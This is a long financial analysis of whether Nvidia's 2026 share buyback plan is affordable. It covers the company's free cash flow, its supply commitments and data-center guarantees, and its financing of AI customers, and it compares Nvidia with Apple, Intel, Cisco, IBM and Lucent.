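Nvidia generated $127 billion of free cash flow in the four quarters to July 2026 and paid out about $62 billion of it, or 49%, in repurchases and dividends. Spending the rest of its authorization by January 2028, while also paying dividends, would take about 60% more cash per week than the company generated in those four quarters. The plan therefore depends largely on future growth.

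### Where the cash comes from

The table gives Nvidia's figures in billions of dollars. The payout ratio is repurchases plus dividends, divided by free cash flow.

| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Payout ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2023 | 27.0 | 57% | 5.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 278% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 60.9 | 73% | 28.1 | 1.1 | 26.9 | 37% |
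| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 75% | 64.1 | 3.2 | 60.7 | 57% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 71% | 102.7 | 6.0 | 96.6 | 43% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 81.6 | 75% | 50.3 | 1.8 | 48.6 | 40% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 96.2 | 75% | 24.1 | 2.7 | 21.3 | 121% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 115.8 | 75% | about 42 (estimate) | about 3 (estimate) | about 39 (estimate) | about 72% |

Nvidia's revenue grew eightfold between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026, and its free cash flow grew almost 26-fold. Free cash flow grew faster mainly because costs rose more slowly than sales. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, rose from 57% to about 75%. Spending on research, sales and administration fell from 36% of revenue in fiscal 2023 to 9% in the first half of fiscal 2027.

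Nvidia's gross margin dipped to 71% in fiscal 2026 mostly because of a one-time $4.5 billion charge in the April 2025 quarter, when gross margin was 60.5%. The charge was for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China and could no longer freely sell there.

Nvidia spends little of this money on factories because it designs its chips and pays other companies to make, package and assemble them. Its capital spending was less than 3% of revenue in fiscal 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, spent about $30 billion on plant and equipment in 2024, roughly a third of its own revenue. Nvidia pays for those factories indirectly, through the price of each chip and commitments to buy in later years.

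### Why profit ran ahead of cash

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia reported $31.9 billion of net income and generated $22.1 billion of free cash flow. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* explains most of the gap. Customers owed Nvidia $33.4 billion at the end of the quarter, $5 billion to $6 billion more than three months earlier. Inventory rose by $4.8 billion, to $19.8 billion, as Nvidia stocked up on parts for coming products. Capital spending used another $1.6 billion, and about $1.4 billion of the profit came from gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies.

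Such accounts are normal for a fast-growing manufacturer. Nvidia pays for components before it ships a system, and the customer pays some weeks after shipment, so while the business is growing, the cash it collects comes from the sales of an earlier, smaller quarter.

The investment gains were much larger in early fiscal 2027. They came to $15.9 billion in the April quarter, enough to lift Nvidia's net income ($58.3 billion) above its operating income ($53.5 billion) even after tax. Without the gains and a few smaller items, profit was $45.5 billion. The gains halved in the July quarter, so reported profit rose only 2% while adjusted profit rose 18%. Net income therefore overstated the AI business's performance in the first quarter and understated its growth in the second.

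Nvidia's free cash flow fell by $27 billion between the April and July quarters, to $21.3 billion, although revenue rose 18%. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia's Blockbuster Quarter Has One Ugly Loose End*, attributes the fall to unpaid invoices, inventory and higher cash taxes. Nvidia took 60 days to collect payment, up from 45, because it had given some large customers longer to pay. Ehsan suggests that either Nvidia is tying up cash as any company doubling in size would, or it has begun to finance its own customers.

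We can partly separate the two readings using the accounts. Receivables, the money customers owe, rose by $22.3 billion in the July quarter. If customers had paid as quickly as in April, receivables would have grown only with sales, by about $7 billion. The other $15 billion came from slower collection. Some of that could come from shipments bunched late in the quarter, but Nvidia cites the longer payment terms, so Ehsan's less comfortable reading seems to explain more of the increase.

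Taxes exaggerated the contrast between the two quarters. Nvidia's accrued liabilities, which include tax it owes but hasn't paid, rose by $7.8 billion in the April quarter and hardly at all in the July quarter. Because neither quarter is typical, their average, $35 billion, is a better guide to how much cash the business was producing.

Nvidia usually files its full quarterly accounts on the day of its results, but in November it put them off for "the coming weeks," according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*. Free cash flow for the October quarter can still be estimated from the headline figures, at about $39 billion. Operating income was $77.5 billion, or about $64 billion after tax at 17%. Share-based pay and depreciation, which use no cash, add back a little over $3 billion. Receivables and inventory, which Insider's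 *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) puts at $81 billion and $39.7 billion, together absorbed about $26 billion of cash, and capital spending took another $3 billion. Prepayments to suppliers or the timing of taxes could easily move the estimate by $5 billion to $10 billion.

On those numbers, customers were taking about 64 days to pay. Collection had slowed again, though by much less than in July.

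The cash-flow statement for the first half of fiscal 2027 also shows what Nvidia did with its money:

| First half of fiscal 2027 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Free cash flow | 69.9 |
| Repurchases | −39.0 |
| Dividends | −6.3 |
| Stakes in other companies, net of sales | −35.2 |
| Taxes on employees' shares | −4.5 |
| Payments relating to Groq, and acquisitions | −3.2 |
| Shortfall | −18.3 |
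| New notes | 24.9 |
| Debt securities sold or matured, net of purchases, and other items | 5.2 |
| Increase in cash | 11.8 |

Free cash flow exceeded repurchases and dividends by almost $25 billion, but that wasn't enough to cover the stakes in other companies as well. In that sense, the June notes paid for those investments as much as for buybacks.

### Nvidia beside earlier leaders

The next table compares the same measures in billions of September 2026 dollars. The inflation adjustment uses the earlier estimate of 336 for that month's consumer price index and the average index for each comparison year. Nvidia's row covers the four quarters to July 2026 and is not adjusted. The rows for Apple and Microsoft cover the years of their record authorizations. Those for the chipmaker Intel and the networking equipment maker Cisco cover their best years for free cash flow, and Cisco has a second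 row for the height of the internet boom. IBM's row covers 2012, when its profit peaked.

| Company and year | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Free cash flow as share of revenue | Free cash flow as share of net income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, to July 2026 | 303 | 75% | 134 | 7 | 127 | 42% | 66% |
| Apple, 2024 | 419 | 46% | 127 | 10 | 117 | 28% | 116% |
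| Apple, 2018 | 355 | 38% | 104 | 18 | 86 | 24% | 108% |
| Microsoft, 2004 | 66 | 82% | 26 | 2 | 24 | 37% | 165% |
| Intel, 2020 | 101 | 56% | 46 | 19 | 27 | 27% | 101% |
| Cisco, 2000 | 37 | 64% | 12 | 2 | 10 | 27% | 189% |
| Cisco, 2023 | 63 | 63% | 22 | 1 | 21 | 33% | 151% |
| IBM, 2012 | 153 | 48% | 29 | 6 | 23 | 15% | 93% |

(IBM's own measure, which leaves out its lending to customers, is higher, at $18.2 billion in 2012 or about $27 billion in 2026 dollars.)

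Nvidia turned a larger share of its revenue into free cash flow than any other company in the table. Its total is also the largest shown, but the table doesn't include Apple's best year, fiscal 2022, when Apple generated $111 billion, or about $128 billion in 2026 dollars. After the fastest growth any company of its size has had, Nvidia had roughly matched that by July. If the October estimate is about right, Nvidia's total for its latest four quarters is around $144 billion, clearly above Apple's best year.

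Nvidia ranks lowest in the last column, having collected 66 cents of free cash for each dollar of profit, or about 75 cents if investment gains are excluded from profit. Every other company in the table collected at least 93 cents, and most collected more than a dollar. Microsoft's customers paid for software licences in advance. Apple's phone buyers pay at once, while Apple pays its suppliers later. Nvidia now waits for payment from some of its biggest buyers. It may collect the money later, in which case its cash flow will catch up with its profit once growth slows.

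The authorizations themselves can be measured in months of free cash flow, in the dollars of the time:

| Authorization | Sum | Free cash flow, year used | Months of free cash flow | Payout ratio in that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, September 2026 | $150 billion | $127 billion, to July 2026 | 14 | 49% |
| Apple, May 2024 | $110 billion | $109 billion, fiscal 2024 | 12 | 101% |
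| Apple, May 2018 | $100 billion | $64 billion, fiscal 2018 | 19 | 135% |
| Microsoft, July 2004 | $30 billion | $13.5 billion, fiscal 2004 | 27 | 38% |

Nvidia's increase is unremarkable by this measure. It looks larger if we count the whole $235 billion available in September, which equals 22 months of free cash flow.

The payout ratios differ for reasons that aren't visible in the authorizations. Apple paid out 135% of its free cash flow in fiscal 2018 because it was spending money saved in earlier years. By 2024 it was paying out everything it earned. Microsoft's 38% is from the year before its plan began, and the special dividend raised the ratio to about 280% the next year. Nvidia also kept about half its free cash flow in the year before its record authorization, but it spent much of its cash on stakes in other companies, while Microsoft had let its cash accumulate.

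### What the plan implies about future cash

In June 2026 Huang pledged that Nvidia would return at least half of its free cash flow to shareholders. Over the four quarters to July, it was already returning almost exactly half. Huang resigned in November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. According to Insider, Nvidia currently expects to use the remaining authorization through fiscal 2028, so the plan seems to remain in place under Kress.

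Nvidia had $227.3 billion left to spend on buybacks on 25 October. Five more dividends of 25 cents a share, on about 24.1 billion shares, would cost $30 billion by the end of January 2028. If Nvidia also spent the full buyback balance by then, it would return $257 billion to shareholders. If that were half of its free cash flow, Nvidia would be expecting to generate $515 billion in fifteen months.

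Nvidia pledged to return *at least* half of its free cash flow, so $257 billion of payments implies free cash flow of at most $515 billion. The pledge doesn't imply a minimum, because Nvidia could fund the payments by returning all of a free cash flow of $257 billion, or with less if it borrowed or used savings. On 26 July Nvidia held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities and $42.8 billion in marketable shares of other companies, against $33.4 billion of debt.

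Nvidia's sales forecast helps to narrow the range. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress raised the forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth from 70% to 75% on the November earnings call. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* gives a revenue outlook of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the January 2027 quarter. At the midpoint, fiscal 2027 revenue would be $424 billion, and 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to $741 billion. Including the January quarter, revenue over the period of the plan would be $871 billion.

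If free cash flow were 40% of revenue, slightly below the 42% of the four quarters to July, it would come to about $349 billion, and the full plan would take 74% of it. Reaching $515 billion would require free cash flow of 59% of revenue. Nvidia achieved that in the April quarter but has never exceeded 47% over a full fiscal year. The $515 billion figure is therefore much too high to be a sensible estimate of what the board expects.

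Nvidia could also keep Huang's pledge without using the full authorization. Half of $349 billion is about $174 billion, so after $30 billion of dividends it would need to buy back about $144 billion of shares, leaving more than $80 billion of the authorization unused.

A flat 40% is crude, however, because growth uses cash. A more careful estimate starts from the January outlook, which has gross margins of 71% to 72%, operating expenses of about 8.5% of revenue and tax of about 17%. That leaves roughly 52 cents of after-tax profit on each dollar of sales. The estimate also assumes that share-based pay and depreciation roughly offset capital spending, and that receivables and inventory together stay at their October level of slightly more than one quarter's revenue.

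For fiscal 2028 revenue to reach $741 billion, quarterly sales would have to climb to about $233 billion by the end of the year. Receivables and inventory would then double, from $121 billion to about $243 billion. Profit of $456 billion, less the extra $122 billion, leaves free cash flow of about $334 billion. This is close to the 40% estimate, and the method can be rerun with slower growth:

| Revenue growth in fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2028 revenue | Free cash flow at 40% of revenue | Plan as share of it | Free cash flow with receivables and inventory counted | Plan as share of it |
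| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% (Nvidia's forecast) | $741 billion | $349 billion | 74% | $334 billion | 77% |
| 40% | $593 billion | $289 billion | 89% | $325 billion | 79% |
| 14% (sales stay at January's weekly rate) | $483 billion | $245 billion | 105% | $315 billion | 82% |
| −20% | $339 billion | $188 billion | 137% | $296 billion | 87% |

Free cash flow is for the fifteen months to January 2028.

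The results of the two methods diverge as growth slows. On the flat 40%, Nvidia needs revenue growth of at least 21% to pay for the plan out of free cash flow. On the more careful method, it can pay in every row, because slower growth requires it to put less money into inventory and unpaid invoices. In the last row it gets money back, as customers settle old bills faster than new ones build up.

I trust the second method for the middle rows but not for the last. There it assumes that profit margins hold while sales fall by a fifth, that customers pay what they owe, and that Nvidia can stop buying parts. In a slump, all three assumptions could fail at once, partly because Nvidia has already promised suppliers so much.

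Nvidia forecasts sales of $130 billion for the January quarter, which has fourteen weeks instead of thirteen. Adjusted to thirteen weeks, that is about $121 billion, only 4% more than in the October quarter, after three quarters of growth between 18% and 20%. For sales to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, they would have to return to growing about 18% every quarter. Nvidia has been beating its forecasts (it forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and sold $115.8 billion), so the 4% may well prove too low. Still, the buyback plan looks easily affordable only if investors accept either the forecast or the assumption that today's margins will last.

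This also leaves nothing for other investments. Nvidia spent a net $35 billion on stakes in other companies in half a year. At that pace, it would spend about $89 billion more over the period of the plan. Adding the $257 billion and about $11 billion of employees' taxes brings the total to $357 billion, slightly more than either estimate of free cash flow at 75% growth. Nvidia could buy fewer stakes, borrow, or finish the buyback late. Finishing late would be easiest because no one would have to approve it.

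### How long earlier leaders' cash flow lasted

Intel is the worst precedent. From 2018 to 2020 it spent $38.5 billion on buybacks and almost $17 billion on dividends, together a little more than its free cash flow for those years. Free cash flow reached $21 billion in 2020, fell by almost half in 2021, and was negative by 2022. From 2022 to 2024 Intel spent about $39 billion more than its operations brought in, nearly the same amount as it had spent on buybacks from 2018 to 2020.

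Intel had fallen behind TSMC in manufacturing and had to build expensive new factories just as its sales weakened. It stopped repurchases in early 2021, cut its dividend by two-thirds in 2023 and suspended it in late 2024. In 2025 it sold new shares to the US government at $20.47 and to Nvidia at $23.28, after paying around $50 a share for its own stock in 2019 and 2020.

Keeping the $38.5 billion might not have saved Intel, whose trouble began as an engineering failure when it had plenty of money. But the buybacks left it with less to spend on catching up. A reader of the 2020 accounts could not have told how soon the cash would run out, since Intel's free cash flow that year was its highest ever.

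Nvidia can't fail in quite the same way. It owns no chip factories, so falling behind would reduce its sales and margin before it led to tens of billions of dollars in construction spending. Cisco is the closer parallel for that kind of decline. It sold the equipment that the internet boom of the late 1990s ran on, also relied on outside manufacturers, and had a gross margin of 64% in fiscal 2000. Then its customers cut their orders, and quarterly revenue fell 36% in six months, from $6.7 billion in the quarter to January 2001 to $4.3 billion in the quarter to July. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory and reported a loss for the year.

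Its cash flow held up surprisingly well. Operations brought in $6.4 billion in fiscal 2001, slightly more than in the boom year before. Free cash flow fell from $5.1 billion to $4.1 billion and did not pass its 2000 level until fiscal 2004. This record gives some support to the more forgiving method in the table above, at least for a company with a strong product and customers who mostly paid.

Cisco's use of its cash is less encouraging. It began buying back shares in September 2001, after the crash, and had spent about $65 billion by July 2010, roughly all of its free cash flow over those years. It bought around 3.1 billion shares, but the number outstanding fell by only about 1.7 billion because Cisco kept issuing shares to employees and for acquisitions. Although Cisco's business generated real cash, shareholders who bought at the 2000 peak waited until December 2025 for the share price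 to recover.

IBM declined much more slowly. From 2010 to 2014 it spent $70 billion on repurchases, which together with dividends came to about 120% of its free cash flow. The repurchases were partly meant to help IBM reach a target of $20 in earnings per share by 2015, which it abandoned in October 2014. By then its revenue had been falling for more than two years, and it kept falling until late 2017. IBM's own measure of free cash flow fell from $18.2 billion in 2012 to $12.7 billion in 2024, a drop of about half after inflation, although IBM also spun off a large services business in 2021.

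Microsoft's annual free cash flow rose from $13.5 billion in fiscal 2004 to about $74 billion in fiscal 2024, without a comparable collapse. It slipped to $72 billion the next year, even though cash from operations grew 15%, because capital spending rose by $20 billion, largely for AI data centers, with some of the money going to Nvidia.

Nvidia's shareholders would like the company to follow Apple's example. From fiscal 2018 through 2025, Apple generated about $708 billion of free cash flow and returned about $767 billion to shareholders, covering the difference with cash it had already accumulated. Customers kept replacing their phones and bought a growing range of Apple's services between upgrades.

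Apple's free cash flow grew unevenly. It fell 27% between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2017, from $70 billion to $51 billion, and didn't pass its old peak until 2020. Apple announced its record 2018 buyback authorization during that stretch. Free cash flow has drifted down again since 2022, to $99 billion in fiscal 2025, with little effect on buybacks. Apple could keep buying back shares because it had savings and its sales never fell by much for long.

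In fiscal 2023, before the AI boom, demand for gaming chips dropped and Nvidia's revenue was flat. Its free cash flow fell by more than half, from $8.0 billion to $3.8 billion, as inventory doubled and it paid suppliers for parts it had ordered when demand was stronger. It still spent $10 billion on buybacks that year, mostly out of savings. That worked because the sum was small and sales then surged. A similar shortfall in fiscal 2028 would be many times larger than the cash Nvidia held in July.

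## Commitments and customers' accounts: other claims on the cash, and its source

On 25 October 2026, Nvidia had supply commitments of about $390 billion, guarantees of up to $118 billion, and lease and cloud service commitments of about $102 billion. Together these far exceed the $227.3 billion left for buybacks, but most of the supply commitments are ordinary costs of goods that Nvidia expects to sell, and the guarantees have cost it nothing so far. The danger for the buyback is a fall in demand for AI systems, because Nvidia would then collect less cash just as more of these commitments and guarantees came due.

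### What Nvidia has promised to pay

Nvidia's supply commitments oblige it to buy components or manufacturing capacity. They rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July. Most of the increase was for memory chips, whose prices were rising steeply. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the October total at $390 billion. Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the largest portions fall in the first three years. The agreements run through the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

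Free cash flow is what remains after Nvidia has paid its suppliers, so subtracting the $390 billion from it would be a mistake. If Nvidia meets its sales forecast, it will sell about $871 billion of goods in the fifteen months to January 2028. At a gross margin of 71.5%, those goods would cost about $248 billion. Nvidia has therefore committed to buy roughly 1.6 times what it would need for that period, which is reasonable if sales keep growing afterwards.

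The commitments become a burden if sales fall. Suppose Nvidia must take delivery evenly over three years, or about $163 billion in those fifteen months, and revenue drops by 20% in fiscal 2028. The goods it sold would cost only about $134 billion, leaving it with almost $30 billion of parts it didn't need. Paying for them would use up most of the $39 billion of estimated free cash flow left in that case after the full cost of the buyback and dividends. Nvidia might persuade suppliers to wait, or it might resell the memory, though probably not at a good price in a slump.

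The lease and cloud commitments are spread over a much longer period. Nvidia rents data centers and computing capacity for its own research, on leases of up to 20 years with start dates that run until fiscal 2033. Cloud agreements made up $29 billion of the July total, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Even if the whole $102 billion fell due over ten years, payments would average about $10 billion a year.

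Nvidia's investments in AI companies are assets, and it has already paid for most of them. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, puts all its stakes, including those in OpenAI, Anthropic and the data center developer SB Energy, at nearly $100 billion.

| Item | Amount | When it takes cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
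| Supply commitments | about $390 billion | As suppliers deliver, mostly within three years |
| Guarantees | up to $118 billion | Only if a partner defaults and other conditions are met |
| Leases and cloud services | about $102 billion | As Nvidia uses the space and capacity, in some cases over 20 years |
| Stakes in other companies (July) | nearly $100 billion | Mostly paid already |

Several people have added these figures together. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, calculated about $500 billion on the August call, and Shilov gives $540 billion for suppliers and customers in October. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, counted a "stack" of $581 billion in August by including $101 billion of stakes. That total combines bills Nvidia will certainly receive, bills it may never receive, and shares it could sell. It is a fair measure of Nvidia's exposure to AI, but it is more than Nvidia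 will have to pay.

The items are also linked through demand. If demand holds up, customers' payments cover the suppliers' bills and the guarantees cost nothing, but if it collapses, Nvidia could be paying for unwanted memory and a defaulting partner's rent while its stakes lose value. A forecast that treats each item as a separate, small risk would leave out the chance of these losses happening together.

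### When the guarantees apply

A guarantee is a promise to pay another company's obligation if that company does not. Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion in the October quarter to $118 billion, of which $105 billion relates to one data center campus in Ohio, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The rest supports other partners, including neoclouds, which are newer companies that rent out AI computing capacity and often borrow heavily to buy it. If the limit on the Ohio guarantee hasn't changed, the guarantees for these other partners grew from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion.

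EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by 25 October, and that its exposure grows gradually as partners build the projects. The $118 billion is the most Nvidia could owe once everything is built.

In November, Kress said the Ohio guarantee takes effect only when financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. Kress called this a clarification of existing terms and said Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance.

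These conditions protect Nvidia from projects that never get started, but they offer much less protection if a tenant runs out of money after the buildings are finished, when Nvidia could owe the most.

It's also unclear how long the stricter approach will last. Technopolis News cites reports that Kress had resisted Huang's larger deals and cut the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. Huang has since returned to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that Kress said on 1 December that everything was "completely still intact." Her statement suggests continuity but doesn't show who will decide on the next guarantee.

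Neoclouds may soon need more help. Parekh writes that in one week of October, shares in three of the best known, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15% to 20%, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%. *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia was then in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had tried and failed to list its shares.

### Who pays Nvidia

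Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, bought $49 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the July quarter, or 51% of its total revenue. AI companies, neoclouds, other businesses and governments bought another $40 billion. In *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, Estrada (2026) presented the results as a tough rebuttal to people who see an AI bubble.

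Kress said on the August call that hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own, so some of the $40 billion depends on the same few companies. Four direct customers accounted for 61% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025, according to its filing. Some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for others, so these four may not be the final users of the chips.

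The table uses the hyperscalers' accounts to show how much cash they had available before the latest increase in spending. Figures are in billions of dollars for calendar 2025, except Microsoft's, which are for the year to June 2025.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Free cash flow a year earlier | Repurchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 165 | 91 | 73 | 73 | about 45 |
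| Amazon | 140 | 128 | 11 | 38 | none |
| Meta | 116 | 72 | 44 | 52 | 26 |
| Microsoft | 136 | 65 | 72 | 74 | 18 |

Together the four companies brought in about $556 billion in cash from their operations in 2025 and spent about $357 billion on property and equipment. This cash was enough to pay for their data centers, although Amazon had little left over. They also borrowed during the year, with long-term debt rising from about $11 billion to $47 billion at Alphabet and doubling to about $59 billion at Meta.

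In 2026 these companies' capital spending has probably outgrown their cash from operations. Kress said in August that capital spending by the top five hyperscalers would reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. She didn't name the five, but they are presumably these four and Oracle. To cover $800 billion, their cash from operations would have to rise by roughly 40% in a year. Otherwise they must borrow, draw on savings or pay less to their shareholders.

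In February, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on property and equipment in 2026, more than all the cash its operations generated in 2025. It also paused its buybacks in 2026, at least until late September. Amazon had bought back no shares since 2022, and Meta bought none in the last quarter of 2025.

Some of the cash behind Nvidia's buyback would otherwise have gone to its customers' shareholders. Alphabet stopped buying back its own shares and spent more on data centers. Part of that money went to Nvidia, which bought back its own shares. Nvidia earned the cash by selling something its customers wanted. But for investors who own both companies, as anyone with an S&P 500 fund does, the record authorization partly replaces buybacks they used to get from other companies.

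Reuters also described a wider fall in US buybacks, of about 50% between July and 23 September, but this is weaker evidence of this effect. The fall covers less than three months, and companies often buy unevenly within a quarter, as Nvidia does. Higher interest rates or share prices could also have discouraged buybacks at companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### How Nvidia helps to finance its own sales

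Critics call some of Nvidia's deals circular financing, meaning that Nvidia provides money or credit to companies that then buy its products. The Ohio campus, known as PORTS-Pike, is the largest documented example. Nvidia announced it in August 2026, and it works roughly like this:

1. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese group SoftBank, builds data centers in Ohio with 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The campus will use only Nvidia systems.
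2. OpenAI is growing fast but lacks the long financial record that lenders want before they fund such a project. Nvidia therefore guarantees SB Energy's leases up to a limit of $105 billion.
3. With Nvidia's promise behind the rent, lenders have more confidence that they will get their money back, so SB Energy can borrow more easily.
4. OpenAI, or a company that finances the equipment for it, fills the buildings with Nvidia systems. Nvidia says it earns about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt from its Vera Rubin generation, which would make about $170 billion for the campus.
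5. OpenAI pays its bills from customers' fees and from money it raises from lenders and investors, one of which is Nvidia.
6. If the rent goes unpaid, Nvidia pays it up to the limit, and can look for another company to use the site.

At a gross margin of 72%, Nvidia would make about $122 billion on the first set of systems before overheads and tax, slightly more than the largest possible payment under the guarantee. The deal could therefore make sense for Nvidia, provided that somebody pays for the systems. Nvidia could also sell replacement systems to the same site later.

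Nvidia supports smaller cloud companies, or neoclouds, differently. Under a take-or-pay commitment, it agrees to pay for a minimum amount of a data center's capacity even if it doesn't use it. Lenders can count on that income, and Nvidia receives a share of the neocloud's revenue above the minimum. Kress correctly said, "We're not making loans," but if the neocloud can't find enough tenants, Nvidia ends up renting chips it has already sold. Its accounts would show the sale in one year and the rent in later years.

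The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia's role to a central bank's. According to Parekh's account of the article, the total consists of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, plus more than $7 billion invested in AI cloud providers. The word "neoclouds" in the headline is somewhat misleading, because the commitments appear to include the $105 billion for the campus of OpenAI, an AI lab that rents computing capacity for its own use.

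Tunguz argued more broadly that Nvidia was funding data center customers other than hyperscalers by letting them pay later and by investing in them. In the July quarter, Nvidia's sales to these customers grew by 25% from the previous quarter, while its sales to hyperscalers grew by 13%. Unpaid invoices had reached $63 billion.

Nvidia says it gave the longer terms to customers with strong credit ratings, which doesn't fit the part about late payment. The longer terms are still credit from the seller and delay Nvidia's cash, but they aren't evidence that weak customers can't pay.

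The part about investments is stronger, because free cash flow leaves them out. When Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it on Nvidia systems, the sale raises Nvidia's free cash flow, but the $10 billion that paid for it isn't deducted. Someone looking only at free cash flow would think the money came from somewhere other than Nvidia.

Treating every dollar Nvidia spends on stakes as a discount to its customers gives an upper limit on this effect. For the first half of fiscal 2027, deducting the net $35.2 billion it spent on stakes would cut free cash flow from $69.9 billion to $34.7 billion, less than the $45.3 billion Nvidia spent on repurchases and dividends.

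That correction subtracts too much, because not every company Nvidia invests in is a customer, and AI labs also pay for staff, electricity and other companies' chips. Kress estimated that about 70% of venture funding for AI is spent on computing, and Nvidia receives only part of that. If half of the money Nvidia invested came back as orders, corrected free cash flow would be about $52 billion, which would still cover what Nvidia paid to shareholders.

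### How far Nvidia's reply goes

"We know some will call this circular financing," Kress said in August. She argued that the labs had proven technology and fast-growing demand, but too little computing power to meet it. She said their young balance sheets were holding them back, and that by supporting them Nvidia would earn both sales and a return on its shares in them.

Kress also said that the nearly $50 billion invested in AI labs was "a small fraction" of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period. The sum is about 39% of the $127 billion of free cash flow Nvidia generated in the four quarters to July, so it is small only compared with several years of forecast cash flow.

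Nvidia couldn't have generated the cash it has collected so far just by funding customers who then bought its chips, because much of it came from companies with large, profitable businesses of their own. Major AI labs will supply about 15% of data center revenue in 2026, Kress estimated, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). That is around $59 billion. Most of the rest comes from companies like Amazon, which agreed in August to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of fiscal 2029.

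The forecast depends much more on the labs. In August, Kress expected the labs that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet to contribute about a quarter of its business the following year. A quarter of the current fiscal 2028 forecast is about $185 billion. The two estimates may not cover the same labs, but together they imply that roughly two-fifths of Nvidia's forecast growth would come from customers it helps to finance.

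If those labs bought nothing in fiscal 2028 and everyone else bought as forecast, Nvidia's revenue would be about $556 billion, 31% more than in fiscal 2027. Under the stricter of the two methods used earlier, 21% growth was enough to pay for the whole buyback and the dividends from free cash flow, so by this calculation Nvidia could afford the plan without sales to the labs it supports.

But other customers would probably buy less than forecast, because the hyperscalers are building partly for the same labs. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of signed contracts. As a sign of demand, Kress cites the cloud industry's $2.5 trillion backlog, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier. Some of that backlog is promises by AI labs to pay far more than their current revenue. If the labs couldn't pay, the hyperscalers would have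 less reason to order chips, even though they could afford them.

Nvidia's last safeguard is that other customers can use the same chips. This is convincing while chips are scarce. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied sales would double in the next year, but that limited supply was holding growth to about 70%. If one lab failed under those conditions, other customers would want its capacity. The safeguard would help much less if investors lost confidence in AI labs generally, because computing capacity would lose value everywhere.

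The cash Nvidia has already received is therefore much better evidence of demand than the cash it needs for the rest of the plan.

### Apple's buyers and Lucent's borrowers

Apple's cash came from a far wider group of customers, so no single customer's decision could have stopped its buyback. Apple said in January 2026 that more than 2.5 billion of its devices were in use. Many buyers pay in instalments, but mostly to phone companies and banks, so Apple loses little if a particular household can't pay. Its annual revenue fell by only about 2% in fiscal 2019 and about 3% in fiscal 2023.

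Apple did have one very large payer, Google, which paid about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents in the US antitrust case against Google. That was a significant part of Apple's $111 billion of free cash flow that year, but most of the total would have remained without it. Nvidia would find it harder to replace any one of its biggest customers.

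Telecommunications equipment makers are a more worrying comparison. In the late 1990s, new telephone and internet companies wanted networks they couldn't afford, and their suppliers offered them credit. By 2000 Lucent, one of the largest American suppliers, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or about 24% of its annual revenue. One borrower, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million.

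Nvidia's guarantees are larger relative to its sales than Lucent's commitments were. The $118 billion maximum is about a third of the $362 billion of revenue Nvidia reported in the four quarters to October 2026. But Nvidia is far better able to bear a loss. Lucent had already lent out much of its money, and its operations generated hardly any cash during the boom. Nvidia has paid nothing on its guarantees, and it generates more free cash in a year than the $118 billion they could cost.

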